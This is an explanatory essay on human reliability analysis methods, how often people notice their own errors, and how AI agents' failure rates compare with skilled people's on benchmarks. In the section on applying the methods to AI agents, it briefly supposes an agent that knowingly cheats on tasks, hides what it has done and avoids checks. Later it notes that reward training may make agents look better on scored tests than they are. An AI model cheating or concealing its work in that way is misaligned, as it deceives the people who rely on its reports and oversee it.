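A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work. J. C. Williams developed a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board in the 1980s. The analyst picks one of nine general types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and then looks through a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies. The nominal probability is then multiplied by this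 factor for every condition present:

factor = (multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

A standard example is an operator who has to isolate a bypass route in a plant. This counts as restoring or shifting a system by following procedures, with some checking, which has a nominal failure probability of 0.003. The operator is inexperienced, has to use a technique opposite to the usual one, and underestimates the danger.

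| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion that applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misperceived risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The estimate is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4, or about 0.11. The three conditions raise the failure rate from about once in 330 attempts to about once in nine.

Analysts choose the proportions by judgement, and the result depends heavily on them. Halving all three would give 0.03. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the conditions don't affect one another, but the operator may misjudge the risk because of inexperience. The product can exceed 1. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives a nominal probability of 0.16 for complex tasks that require a high level of comprehension and skill, and a multiplier of up to 11 for time pressure. Their product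 is 1.76, which analysts treat as certain failure.

SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, needs even fewer categories. Analysts classify a task as diagnosis, with a nominal error probability of 0.01, or action, with 0.001, or as a combination of the two. They then rate eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Multiplying the ratings gives a combined factor F, and a correction keeps the result below 1:

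error probability = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

For a diagnosis under conditions with a combined factor of 200, multiplication would give an error probability of 2, but the corrected formula gives 0.67. SPAR-H analysts still use THERP's levels of dependence.

IDHEAS, which the NRC set out in its general form in 2021, replaces those levels. Analysts first divide a task into mental functions, such as detecting a problem and deciding what to do, and consider how each could fail. To assess dependence, they ask how the first failure changes the situation for later actions. For example, a crew that has misdiagnosed a leak may have less time left and be looking at the wrong instruments. This gives analysts a reason for the dependence they assume, but they need to know much more about the task.

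### How well do the methods predict?

According to *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008), a valid method should give accurate predictions, and competent teams that use it should get similar results.

The best-known test of accuracy is a 1997 study by Barry Kirwan and colleagues. Thirty practitioners each estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks for which the researchers knew the true probabilities. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used a method called JHEDI. Estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, and no method clearly beat the others. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38% within a factor of three.

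That is good enough to tell a dangerous task from a safe one, but if the true probability is 1%, an estimate of 0.1% or 10% is still within a factor of ten. Fixing 90% of errors also reduces the number that remain by a factor of ten, so an estimate this rough could not show whether anyone was checking the work.

Predictions about emergencies are harder to test. In 2004, a working group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2015) named the scarcity of data on human performance as a significant challenge. The International HRA Empirical Study then compared analysts' predictions with how real crews performed in a simulator at Halden, Norway, and Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) reported on its pilot phase. The analysts' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. But the teams of analysts mostly used different methods, so it was hard to tell how much of the disagreement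 came from the methods and how much from the analysts.

The US HRA Empirical Study, a follow-up at an American plant's simulator, had more than one team use each method. Teams using the same method still reached different numbers, largely because they disagreed about what the crew would find difficult, which better formulas would not fix.

Simulator studies cannot directly check small failure probabilities. If a crew's true chance of failing an action is one in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that none of the 14 crews in the Halden experiments will fail. But zero failures would also be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure probability as high as 19%. The studies are therefore most informative about hard scenarios in which several crews fail, and about whether analysts predicted why those crews failed.

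### Hollnagel's objection

Some critics think that looking for a human error probability is a mistake. In *Human Reliability Assessment in Context* (2005), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argued that analysts had borrowed the idea from the study of machines. Engineers can divide a machine into components and give each a failure rate, but Hollnagel denied that they can divide human work the same way. He thought that failures depend on the context in which people act, and that analysts should therefore study how that context varies.

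*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) makes the related criticism that analysts still assign a single error probability to a single operator. They also treat workload and time pressure as fixed multipliers, although both change during an emergency and affect each other.

Defenders of the methods can reply that a human error probability applies only under given conditions, which performance-shaping factors and dependence help describe. Kirwan's results also suggest that the estimates are informative. A plant's risk calculation needs some figure for operator error, since leaving it out amounts to assuming that operators never fail.

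This reply works for comparing two procedures in the same control room, but it is much weaker when someone applies a number from one workplace to another. The US study supports Hollnagel here, because the teams disagreed mostly about the context.

### Applying the methods to AI agents

An AI agent's error rate also depends on its context, including its instructions, its tools, and what it is allowed to change. Parts of human reliability analysis could still be useful for agents. An analyst can break an agent's task into actions, ask how someone would notice an error in each, and look for any single error, like the technician's faulty setup, that would spoil several later steps.

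Dependence should be much easier to measure for agents than for people. Yang and Park had at most 16 trials for each pair of actions, but a developer can run an agent and an automated checker on thousands of tasks with known answers. Suppose the checker misses 10% of errors from unrelated sources but 40% of this agent's errors. Then d is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.33, between THERP's moderate and high levels. Swain and Guttmann's advice about similar training suggests that d could be high when the agent and the checker are copies of one model, but this would have to be measured.

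The nominal probabilities don't apply to AI agents, because they describe people who read dials and turn switches. The multipliers for low morale and inexperience don't apply either. Even new tables made for agents could soon be out of date, because developers may replace a model within months. Analysts could use the same figures for human operators for 40 years because people change slowly.

Swain and Guttmann also exclude deliberate harm. Their methods cover people who are trying to do the right thing and sometimes fail, so they don't cover an agent that knowingly cheats on a task or hides what it has done. Such an agent's behaviour may not resemble random error. It may cheat at every opportunity and avoid the checks that would catch an honest error.

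Most recent work that combines AI with human reliability analysis still aims to estimate or prevent human errors. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, AI agents play the members of a control-room crew. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes an agent that advises operators within limits that change with conditions such as their workload. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 carry out an IDHEAS analysis of a ruptured steam generator tube, and two experts reviewed the result. The model knew a lot about the subject and produced a well-structured analysis. But Hildebrandt warns in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (2026) that models used this way can invent facts about a plant and produce plausible numbers that nobody has reviewed.

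*Report 5*, an undated summary on a research wiki, considers how to adapt the methods for operators who work with an AI adviser. Analysts could add the AI's reliability and the operator's trust in it to SPAR-H as extra multipliers. The dependence formulas are a bigger problem because they link only two events, while work with an adviser involves three: the earlier action, the AI's recommendation, and the operator's response. IDHEAS may be easier to extend because it already treats teamwork as a separate function.

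*Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a reliability analysis of the agents themselves. It draws on safety-critical engineering to propose twelve measures of whether an agent behaves consistently from run to run, copes with small changes in its conditions, fails predictably, and limits the severity of its errors. These measures describe the agent's overall behavior. A THERP-style analysis would also need the probability of error for each action and the chance that the agent or someone else corrects the error before it affects the outcome.

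## How often do people notice and repair their own mistakes?

Swain and Guttmann assumed, without measurements, that nine in ten technicians would become suspicious of a badly set-up instrument. Psychologists have measured how often people notice their errors in other kinds of work, and the results range from nearly always to never. In one experiment, people searching a database missed 5% of their slips and lapses. In a hospital study, nine nurses made 93 medication errors and noticed none of them. Much of the difference depends on what people can see after making an error.

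### How people notice errors

In *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), the psychologist Abigail Sellen analysed nearly 600 errors from a diary study. The study's 75 participants recorded their errors throughout the day and how they noticed each one, according to Alexander's *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (1998).

| How the person noticed | Share of recorded errors | Example |
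|---|---|---|
| From the outcome | 39.5% | Seeing last year's date on a letter in January |
| By remembering a forgotten step | 26.2% | Passing a bank and recalling an unpaid bill |
| From another person | 15.6% | Hearing from a colleague that a figure is wrong |
| From the action itself | 11.2% | Feeling a finger hit the wrong key |
| From a physical block | 7.6% | Trying the wrong key in a door |

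People can notice an error extremely quickly from the action itself. Blavier and colleagues describe reaction-time experiments in which the muscle for the wrong response began to contract, but the person stopped and gave the right response. These aborted errors were ten times as common as completed ones. People therefore correct most errors of this kind before an observer could count them.

Noticing an error from its outcome takes longer and requires more. The cook who pours milk into the coffee machine must expect the coffee to look a certain way, be able to see the result, and actually look at it. The cook must also realize that their own action caused the problem, since someone who blames the machine may repeat the mistake.

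A physical block doesn't require the person to be attentive at all. Designers sometimes add such blocks deliberately, and call them *forcing functions*.

The diary study shows that people depend on others to catch some of their errors even in everyday life. Someone else had to point out about one in six of the errors that the diarists learned about. The study doesn't show how often people notice their errors, because the diarists couldn't record errors they never learned about.

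### Why wrong plans are hard to notice

When people make a mistake, they do what they intended, so they can notice it only if the outcome differs from what they expected. If an accountant uses the wrong tax rate, the total may still look plausible. Alexander notes that in problem-solving tasks, the expected outcome may also be vague. Someone who has to find out why sales are falling doesn't know in advance what the right answer looks like, so a wrong one may not surprise them.

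Lapses are hard to notice because the person intended the right action but left it out, so there is no action to compare with the intention and often no visible result. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a device that controlled the flow of drugs during heart surgery. Setting it up involved closing a clip, a step that had no obvious connection to how the device worked and appeared on only one page of a 40-page manual. Physicians often forgot it. The device showed no sign of the omission, and checking for it meant taking the assembly apart. Staff found the step easy to forget even after its omission had contributed to an incident.

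Alexander found a similar pattern in aviation incident reports. Most of the errors were lapses or mistakes, and in most of those cases an air traffic controller had to intervene. Few were slips, probably because pilots usually correct slips before they cause anything worth reporting. But incident reports leave out errors that pilots corrected in time, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate for any type of error.

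### Detection rates in experiments

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know which errors people missed. In a 1984 experiment, Carl Martin Allwood had 16 people think aloud while solving two statistics problems so he could compare their reasoning with the right solution. They detected 69% of their errors overall, including 87% of errors in carrying out a step, such as arithmetic slips, but only 52% of errors in choosing a method. Alexander's summary of the results implies that they noticed only about a quarter of the remaining errors, which were mainly skipped steps and errors in more advanced mathematics.

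When people caught an arithmetic slip, they usually noticed it suddenly, without deliberately checking. They caught wrong methods about as often through sudden recognition as through a feeling that something was odd. Panko emphasises a third route in this experiment, saying that people caught many errors when they paused to check their work without suspecting a mistake. By Alexander's figures, however, such checks caught only 2% of errors in carrying out steps and 5% of errors in method.

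In 1987, Antonio Rizzo and colleagues used Jens Rasmussen's classification of errors. *Skill-based* errors are slips and lapses in practised routines. *Rule-based* mistakes come from applying the wrong familiar solution or a bad one. *Knowledge-based* mistakes happen when people have no familiar solution and must work one out.

Sixteen people searched a database while thinking aloud. In one version of the experiment, task complexity varied between sessions. In the other, people looked for a different item in the same record each time. The table gives the results in that order.

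| Type of error | Recognised directly | Noticed through an odd result | Found in a routine check | Never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses | 72%, 82% | 4%, 4% | 7%, 5% | 16%, 5% |
| Rule-based mistakes | 42%, 82% | 35%, 10% | 9%, 3% | 14%, 6% |
| Knowledge-based mistakes | 15%, 29% | 57%, 37% | 10%, 2% | 18%, 32% |

People detected 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. When the tasks varied in complexity, they missed mistakes about as often as slips. They usually recognised a slip directly, but usually noticed a knowledge-based mistake through an odd result. A database search gives a result within moments, which probably explains why people caught so many mistakes. A wrong plan whose results take months to appear could go unnoticed much longer.

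Safety specialists often repeat that people detect about 86% of skill-based errors, 73% of rule-based mistakes and 70% of knowledge-based mistakes. These figures go back to Reason's chapter *The detection of errors* (1990), where he combined a few laboratory studies, including Allwood's and work by Rizzo's group. Detection rates vary a lot around these averages, and *Human Error Types*, an online reference article, gives a range of 75% to 95% for skill-based errors alone.

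The same article attributes 61% of errors to the skill-based level, 27% to the rule-based level and 11% to the knowledge-based level. At the detection rates above, people would notice about 80% of their errors. Skill-based errors would still make up almost half of the errors they missed, because they are so common.

Applying these rates to professionals would require more evidence. The participants worked on short, well-defined tasks, and thinking aloud may have made them more attentive to their errors than people usually are.

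### Nurses and pilots at work

In a 1962 study by Kenneth Barker, nurses noticed none of the errors they made while giving medicines. A colleague of Barker's watched them and recorded 93 errors, 37% of which were missed doses. One nurse made eight errors without being aware of any. The investigators extrapolated to a full year and estimated that about 51,000 errors had occurred at the hospital, while staff had filed 36 reports.

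Alexander's account suggests why the nurses missed so many errors. They worked from medication cards and didn't compare them again with the physician's original orders, so an error on a card could be repeated at every dose. When a patient reacted badly, staff could attribute it to the illness. The observer may also have counted only errors that the nurses hadn't already corrected, in which case the nurses' true detection rate was above zero.

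*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises a much larger set of observations, from more than 4,500 regular flights at 25 airlines. On each flight, an observer sat in the cockpit and recorded the crew's errors, how the crew responded, and what happened next. The airlines guaranteed confidentiality so that pilots would fly as they normally did.

Crews averaged about three errors per flight, and observers saw at least one error on 80% of flights. The crew either didn't notice or didn't respond to about 45% of the errors. About 25% of all errors had consequences: 6% led to another error and 19% put the aircraft in an unsafe state, such as the wrong altitude.

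The 45% combines errors that nobody noticed with errors that a pilot noticed but left alone, perhaps because they seemed harmless. Crews therefore noticed at least 55% of their errors and repaired at most 55%. Each crew had two or more people, so a pilot working alone might do worse. The observers also counted deliberate shortcuts as errors, although a pilot who skips a check on purpose already knows about it.

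At least 20% of all errors received no response and had no consequences, even assuming that crews responded to none of the errors that did have consequences. Most of these were probably procedural errors, such as a missed callout, which made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of those with consequences. Errors in handling the aircraft, such as a wrong flap setting or a wrong altitude entered in the autopilot, made up a third of all errors but three-quarters of those with consequences. More than half of handling errors therefore had consequences, compared with about one in eight procedural errors.

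### From noticing to repairing

People usually repair an error once they notice it themselves. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues in which people did so in 90% of cases. But they need enough time, and the damage has to be reversible.

Woods and colleagues call the time between an error and its first harmful effect the *recovery interval*. A pilot may have many minutes to correct a wrong altitude entered at the gate, but only seconds to correct one entered during an approach. In Merritt and Klinect's airline data, about a third of errors during descent, approach and landing had consequences, compared with about a fifth of errors at other times. This gap fits the idea that errors are harder to correct when there is less time, but the mix of errors may also differ between phases of flight, so time may not explain all of it.

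When an action can't be undone, people have to look for errors before they take it. After the explosion on Apollo 13 in 1970, flight controllers had already shut down one of the spacecraft's fuel cells and wanted to close a valve to a second. Doing so would leave the spacecraft permanently without two-thirds of its power supply. The flight director, Glynn Lunney, repeatedly asked the responsible controller whether he was sure, and the controller consulted his own team once more before Lunney agreed. Lunney later called this "stalling", which was reasonable because he couldn't reverse the decision once the valve closed.

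### Searching for errors afterwards

Many people review their work after finishing it. Reviewing differs from noticing an error while working because the reviewer must search material that is mostly correct and may look correct throughout. Panko has collected data on the share of errors one person finds in such a search.

| Material | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Simple spelling errors | 81% |
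| More complex spelling errors | 66% |
| Spreadsheet errors (nine experiments, over 1,000 people) | 60% |
| Defects in computer code | 20% to 40% |

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Someone who writes 97% of spreadsheet formulas correctly may find only 60% of the errors in a finished spreadsheet.

How often people notice a mistake also depends on the mistake. In an experiment by Anderson (2004), experienced developers searched a spreadsheet that contained 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60% found even the easiest, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, by Galletta and colleagues, people with more spreadsheet experience finished the search faster but found no more errors.

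To see how much a review can help, suppose a worker makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs 69% of those errors along the way, the share that Allwood's participants noticed. The chance that an error remains after 100 steps is about 27%. If the worker then reviews everything and finds and repairs 60% of the remaining errors, the chance falls to about 12%.

That is probably too optimistic, because the worker has already missed the remaining errors once, and many will still look right to them. If the review finds only 30% of these errors, the chance that an error remains is about 20%. Experiments with planted errors can't show which figure is closer, since the people searching for those errors hadn't made them.

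Reviewers of real work don't know how many errors it contains, but they can estimate the number if two people search separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are found by both. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so 15 is probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. If some errors are hard for everybody to see, both reviewers will tend to miss them and the estimate will be too low.

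### Overconfidence

People get very little information about how many errors they miss. Someone who makes ten errors and notices seven remembers only the seven they fixed, so checking seems to have worked every time. Panko argues that people who often correct themselves can remain overconfident because they are proud of the errors they catch and don't know how many are left.

An error can also feel like a right answer. In a puzzle that Panko takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately and confidently answer that the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents, but people check a quick answer only if they distrust it, and ten cents doesn't feel suspicious.

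Even researchers can underestimate how often errors go unnoticed. The director of a study of drivers hitting the wrong pedal worried that the error would be too rare to measure, but it happened about once an hour. Spreadsheet developers in another study said they couldn't see how their work could contain errors, because they had spent so much time testing it. When researchers asked whether they spent 20% to 40% of their time on testing, as Panko recommends, they typically replied that this would be crazy.

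Some programmers log the errors they find in their work to get more accurate feedback, and the results usually shock them. A log includes errors found later, so it can correct a programmer's impression of how well their checks work, but it still omits errors that nobody finds.

### Fixation on a wrong diagnosis

In an emergency, people can remain overconfident in their view for hours, even as evidence against it builds up. In a 1984 study of simulated reactor emergencies, David Woods found that operators readily noticed slips in their own actions but needed someone from outside to identify their misdiagnoses. Woods and colleagues later compared several studies of real and simulated reactor emergencies and found that when a crew's wrong diagnosis was corrected, the correction came mainly from another crew member with a fresh point of view.

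Psychologists use the word *fixation* for failing to revise a diagnosis or plan despite opportunities to do so. The original diagnosis is often reasonable given the early evidence. For example, an operator sees pressure fall and concludes that a pump has failed. When a reading arrives that doesn't fit, the operator blames a faulty sensor, then explains away each later reading in a similar way.

Woods and colleagues describe three forms of fixation. Some people stick to one explanation and repeat the same action or check the same instrument, even though they can see it isn't working. Others jump between many explanations but never consider the right one. Others insist everything is fine and explain away the signs of trouble. The crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl seem to have held on to wrong assessments in this way.

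People also tend to stop looking for evidence once they have some support for their view. Alexander describes a study in which 36 marine engineers dealt with faults in a simulated engine room and made 86 errors, about a quarter of which were misidentified faults. The engineers sometimes went ahead because part of the evidence matched their expectations, without looking for contradictory evidence.

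Telling people to reconsider whenever something doesn't fit would be the wrong response to fixation, because some alarms are false and an operator who pursues every odd reading may never form a coherent picture of the problem. Investigators can easily pick out the reading that should have changed the crew's mind because they know how the accident ended, but the crew had to find it among many others that meant nothing.

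Nuclear plant crews can sometimes correct themselves. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) analysed 38 simulator runs by crews at two plants. In one scenario, a valve leaked while the crew was deliberately cooling the reactor. The cooling explained only some of the changes on their instruments, and most crews noticed the unexplained changes and identified the leak. In each scenario, about 10% of crews had difficulty finding the source of the problem.

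This doesn't contradict Woods's 1984 result, since Roth and colleagues didn't measure what share of wrong diagnoses the crews corrected. But their recordings show one way crews caught their own errors. Operators had to follow detailed written procedures, and some kept asking whether the current procedure was bringing them closer to a safe shutdown. This helped them notice when they were going in a loop and find a procedure to get them out of it.

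## On the same tasks, do AI agents fail more often than skilled people?

On software tasks with checkable answers, the best AI agents of late 2026 usually do at least as well as the skilled people who tried the same tasks, but they still do worse on the few tests that depend on judgement. A direct comparison requires people and agents to attempt the same tasks under the same rules, so researchers can't use the error rates of nurses and pilots, whose work is mostly different from what agents do.

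### How METR builds a human baseline

METR pays skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt its test tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR says it generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and it asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The tasks are self-contained, so nobody needs to know a company's history or ask what a customer meant.

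*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 170 tasks. A program scores every attempt, and people and agents face the same pass mark. For most of the longer tasks, the pass mark is a target score that the person providing the human baseline tries to reach. For seven machine learning research problems, it is the average score of people who worked for about eight hours, so anyone who scores below that average fails.

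The baseliners nearly always succeeded at the shortest tasks but failed about half of their attempts at the others.

| Tasks | Time a skilled person needs | Human attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| Longer software and research tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | 558 | 286 | 51% |

One failure here can cover many hours of work, so the baseliners' 49% failure rate is not directly comparable with the 1% to 10% of items that professionals typically get wrong. The baseliners were also hurrying through unfamiliar problems with no colleague to check the result, so the rate does not mean that software engineers fail at half of what their employers ask them to do.

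People and agents can also fail by giving up. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that the agent had abandoned the task too early in half of them.

### Why successful attempts hide human failure

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.

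Suppose ten people try to fix a bug. Five succeed after two hours each, and the other five give up after six. METR would count this as a two-hour task, although they spent 40 hours on it and produced five working fixes, or one for every eight hours of work. If an agent succeeds at half of such tasks, its 50% time horizon is two hours. The people also failed half the time, so this time horizon doesn't show that the agent fails more often than they do.

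Leaving out people's failed attempts makes agents look worse, which is why ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found longer time horizons when it included them. Other uncertainties matter more. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

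That rate could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. They would have finished sooner than the others could, making the hardest tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Newcomers, veterans and missing people

How well an agent compares with people also depends on how well those people know the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A repair that takes a maintainer one hour might therefore count as a task of 5 to 18 hours if measured by contractors' times. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at that repair may be as good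 as a capable newcomer and still be much less useful than the maintainer.

The longest tasks often have no human attempts. The expanded task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Human attempts at such long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million.

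Estimates of long horizons are very uncertain. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

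A horizon based on estimated times can still show that one agent is better than another, but not whether either agent fails more often than people, because nobody knows how many people would have failed the same tasks.

### METR's results of November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

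The latest AI agents fail half the time at tasks that take a person 27 hours, or about three and a half eight-hour days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) nevertheless describes the models as able to finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also notes that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

The tasks that people did attempt give much better evidence about relative failure rates. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The goal of an optimisation task is a measurable improvement, such as making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, one of METR's earlier examples. An agent can measure the speed after each change and keep the changes that help.

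METR also tested models on tasks where success is harder to check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

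Models are improving at these tasks too. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The size of the remaining gap is hard to judge from so few judgement tasks. Usefulness to METR is also a demanding standard, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many first drafts by human researchers meet it.

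Training may explain why agents do better when a program can check the answer. Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when software can check them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) pointed out that such training could make agents look more useful on automatically scored tests than they are in practice. It also found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

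### A medical test with a large gap

In a controlled test, an AI system can fail much less often than professionals. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October 2026, in which the AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

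The physicians were therefore wrong in 64% of the journal cases and 53% of the emergency cases. These error rates are much higher than those in ordinary practice. In Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues' study in England, 4.3% of consultations involved a possible missed or late diagnosis.

The difference comes partly from the choice of cases. Medical journals publish difficult cases because doctors can learn from them, while a general practitioner sees many patients who need no new diagnosis. Even the emergency cases were probably much harder than a typical day's work, or the scoring was stricter. A general practitioner can also refer patients to a specialist, and can often treat them safely before knowing exactly what is wrong.

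An AI system can do far better than physicians on hard cases but worse overall. If one patient in 100 were as hard to diagnose as the journal cases, and physicians misdiagnosed 4% of the others, their overall error rate would be about 4.6%. An AI system that misdiagnosed 17% of the hard cases and 5% of the others would have an overall error rate of about 5.1%. The 4% and 5% are invented, and MAI-DxO's lead on the emergency cases suggests that it might do well on easier patients too, but a hospital would need to test it on ordinary patients to find out.

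### Why test scores aren't error rates

Software tests have similar problems, because they measure how often an agent fails at selected tasks, and an employer may assign very different ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. The chart alone can't support that conclusion, because most jobs include work that depends on other people and has no automatic test of success.

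Tests also contain mistakes. τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, originally had 50 airline tasks, and reviewers found errors in 24 of them, such as a wrong answer key or ambiguous instructions. An agent that handles a refund correctly can fail such a task. Automatic scoring can also wrongly pass a program that runs correctly but is too badly documented to maintain. These problems matter more as agents improve. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a perfect agent may score 98%, so nobody could tell from that score whether an agent's true failure rate was 2% or one in a million.

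Workplace data suggest that agents do worse on real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models performed less well on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the internal time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

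These ratios are rough because Naam did not have METR measurements for the same models at that success rate and had to estimate them from the models' scores on a broader index of benchmarks. Still, errors in the estimates would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap. It seems more likely that real work is harder for agents, perhaps because it depends on knowledge that employees have and an outsider lacks. Neither company's horizon measures how often its employees would fail at the same tasks.

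### Equal averages, unequal reliability

Even a fair average success rate doesn't show an employer which tasks an agent can be trusted with. Two agents could each succeed in 80% of their attempts at ten tasks, but agent A might always succeed at eight and always fail at the other two, while agent B succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task. An employer can give A the eight tasks and keep the other two for a person. B might fail at any task on any day, and its chance of succeeding at a daily job five days in a row is only 33%.

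Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference as *outcome consistency*. If p is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed, then:

consistency on that task = (2p − 1)²

They average the result over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A therefore scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. The GPT-5 agent that METR examined task by task would score at least about 0.67 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, because it always succeeded at a third of them and always failed at another third.

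Lower consistency can be better when a program can recognise a correct result. The employer can then run B up to five times and get at least one success 99.97% of the time, while running A again will never help with the two tasks it can't do. But retries don't help if nobody can tell a success from a failure, or if a failed attempt has already sent money to the wrong account.

Rabanser and colleagues use three other groups of measures:

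- *Robustness* compares an agent's success rate in normal conditions with its rate when a tool fails, a data format changes, or someone words the instructions differently. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.
- *Predictability* covers whether an agent's confidence matches its results. An agent that always reports 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is well *calibrated*, but its confidence can't show anyone which results to check. That requires *discrimination*, meaning that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
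- *Safety* combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this could do. A violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity.

The safety score is the same for an agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks as for one that does something disastrous in 1%, such as deleting a company's main database. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters.

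### What Rabanser and colleagues found

Researchers tested models on 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answers and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. They ran each task five times, wrote five alternative versions of the instructions, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

| Company | Models tested | Newer model by November 2026 |
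|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two settings, GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 (Pro and Flash), 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash | Gemini 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku (versions 3 and 3.5), Sonnet 4, and Opus (versions 4.5 and 4.7) | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Over the 24 months between the oldest and newest of these models, success rates rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

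Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Few customer service workers would struggle if a customer asked to "end" a subscription instead of "cancel" it.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. An agent might therefore estimate its overall success rate well but still be unable to identify which answers a person should check.

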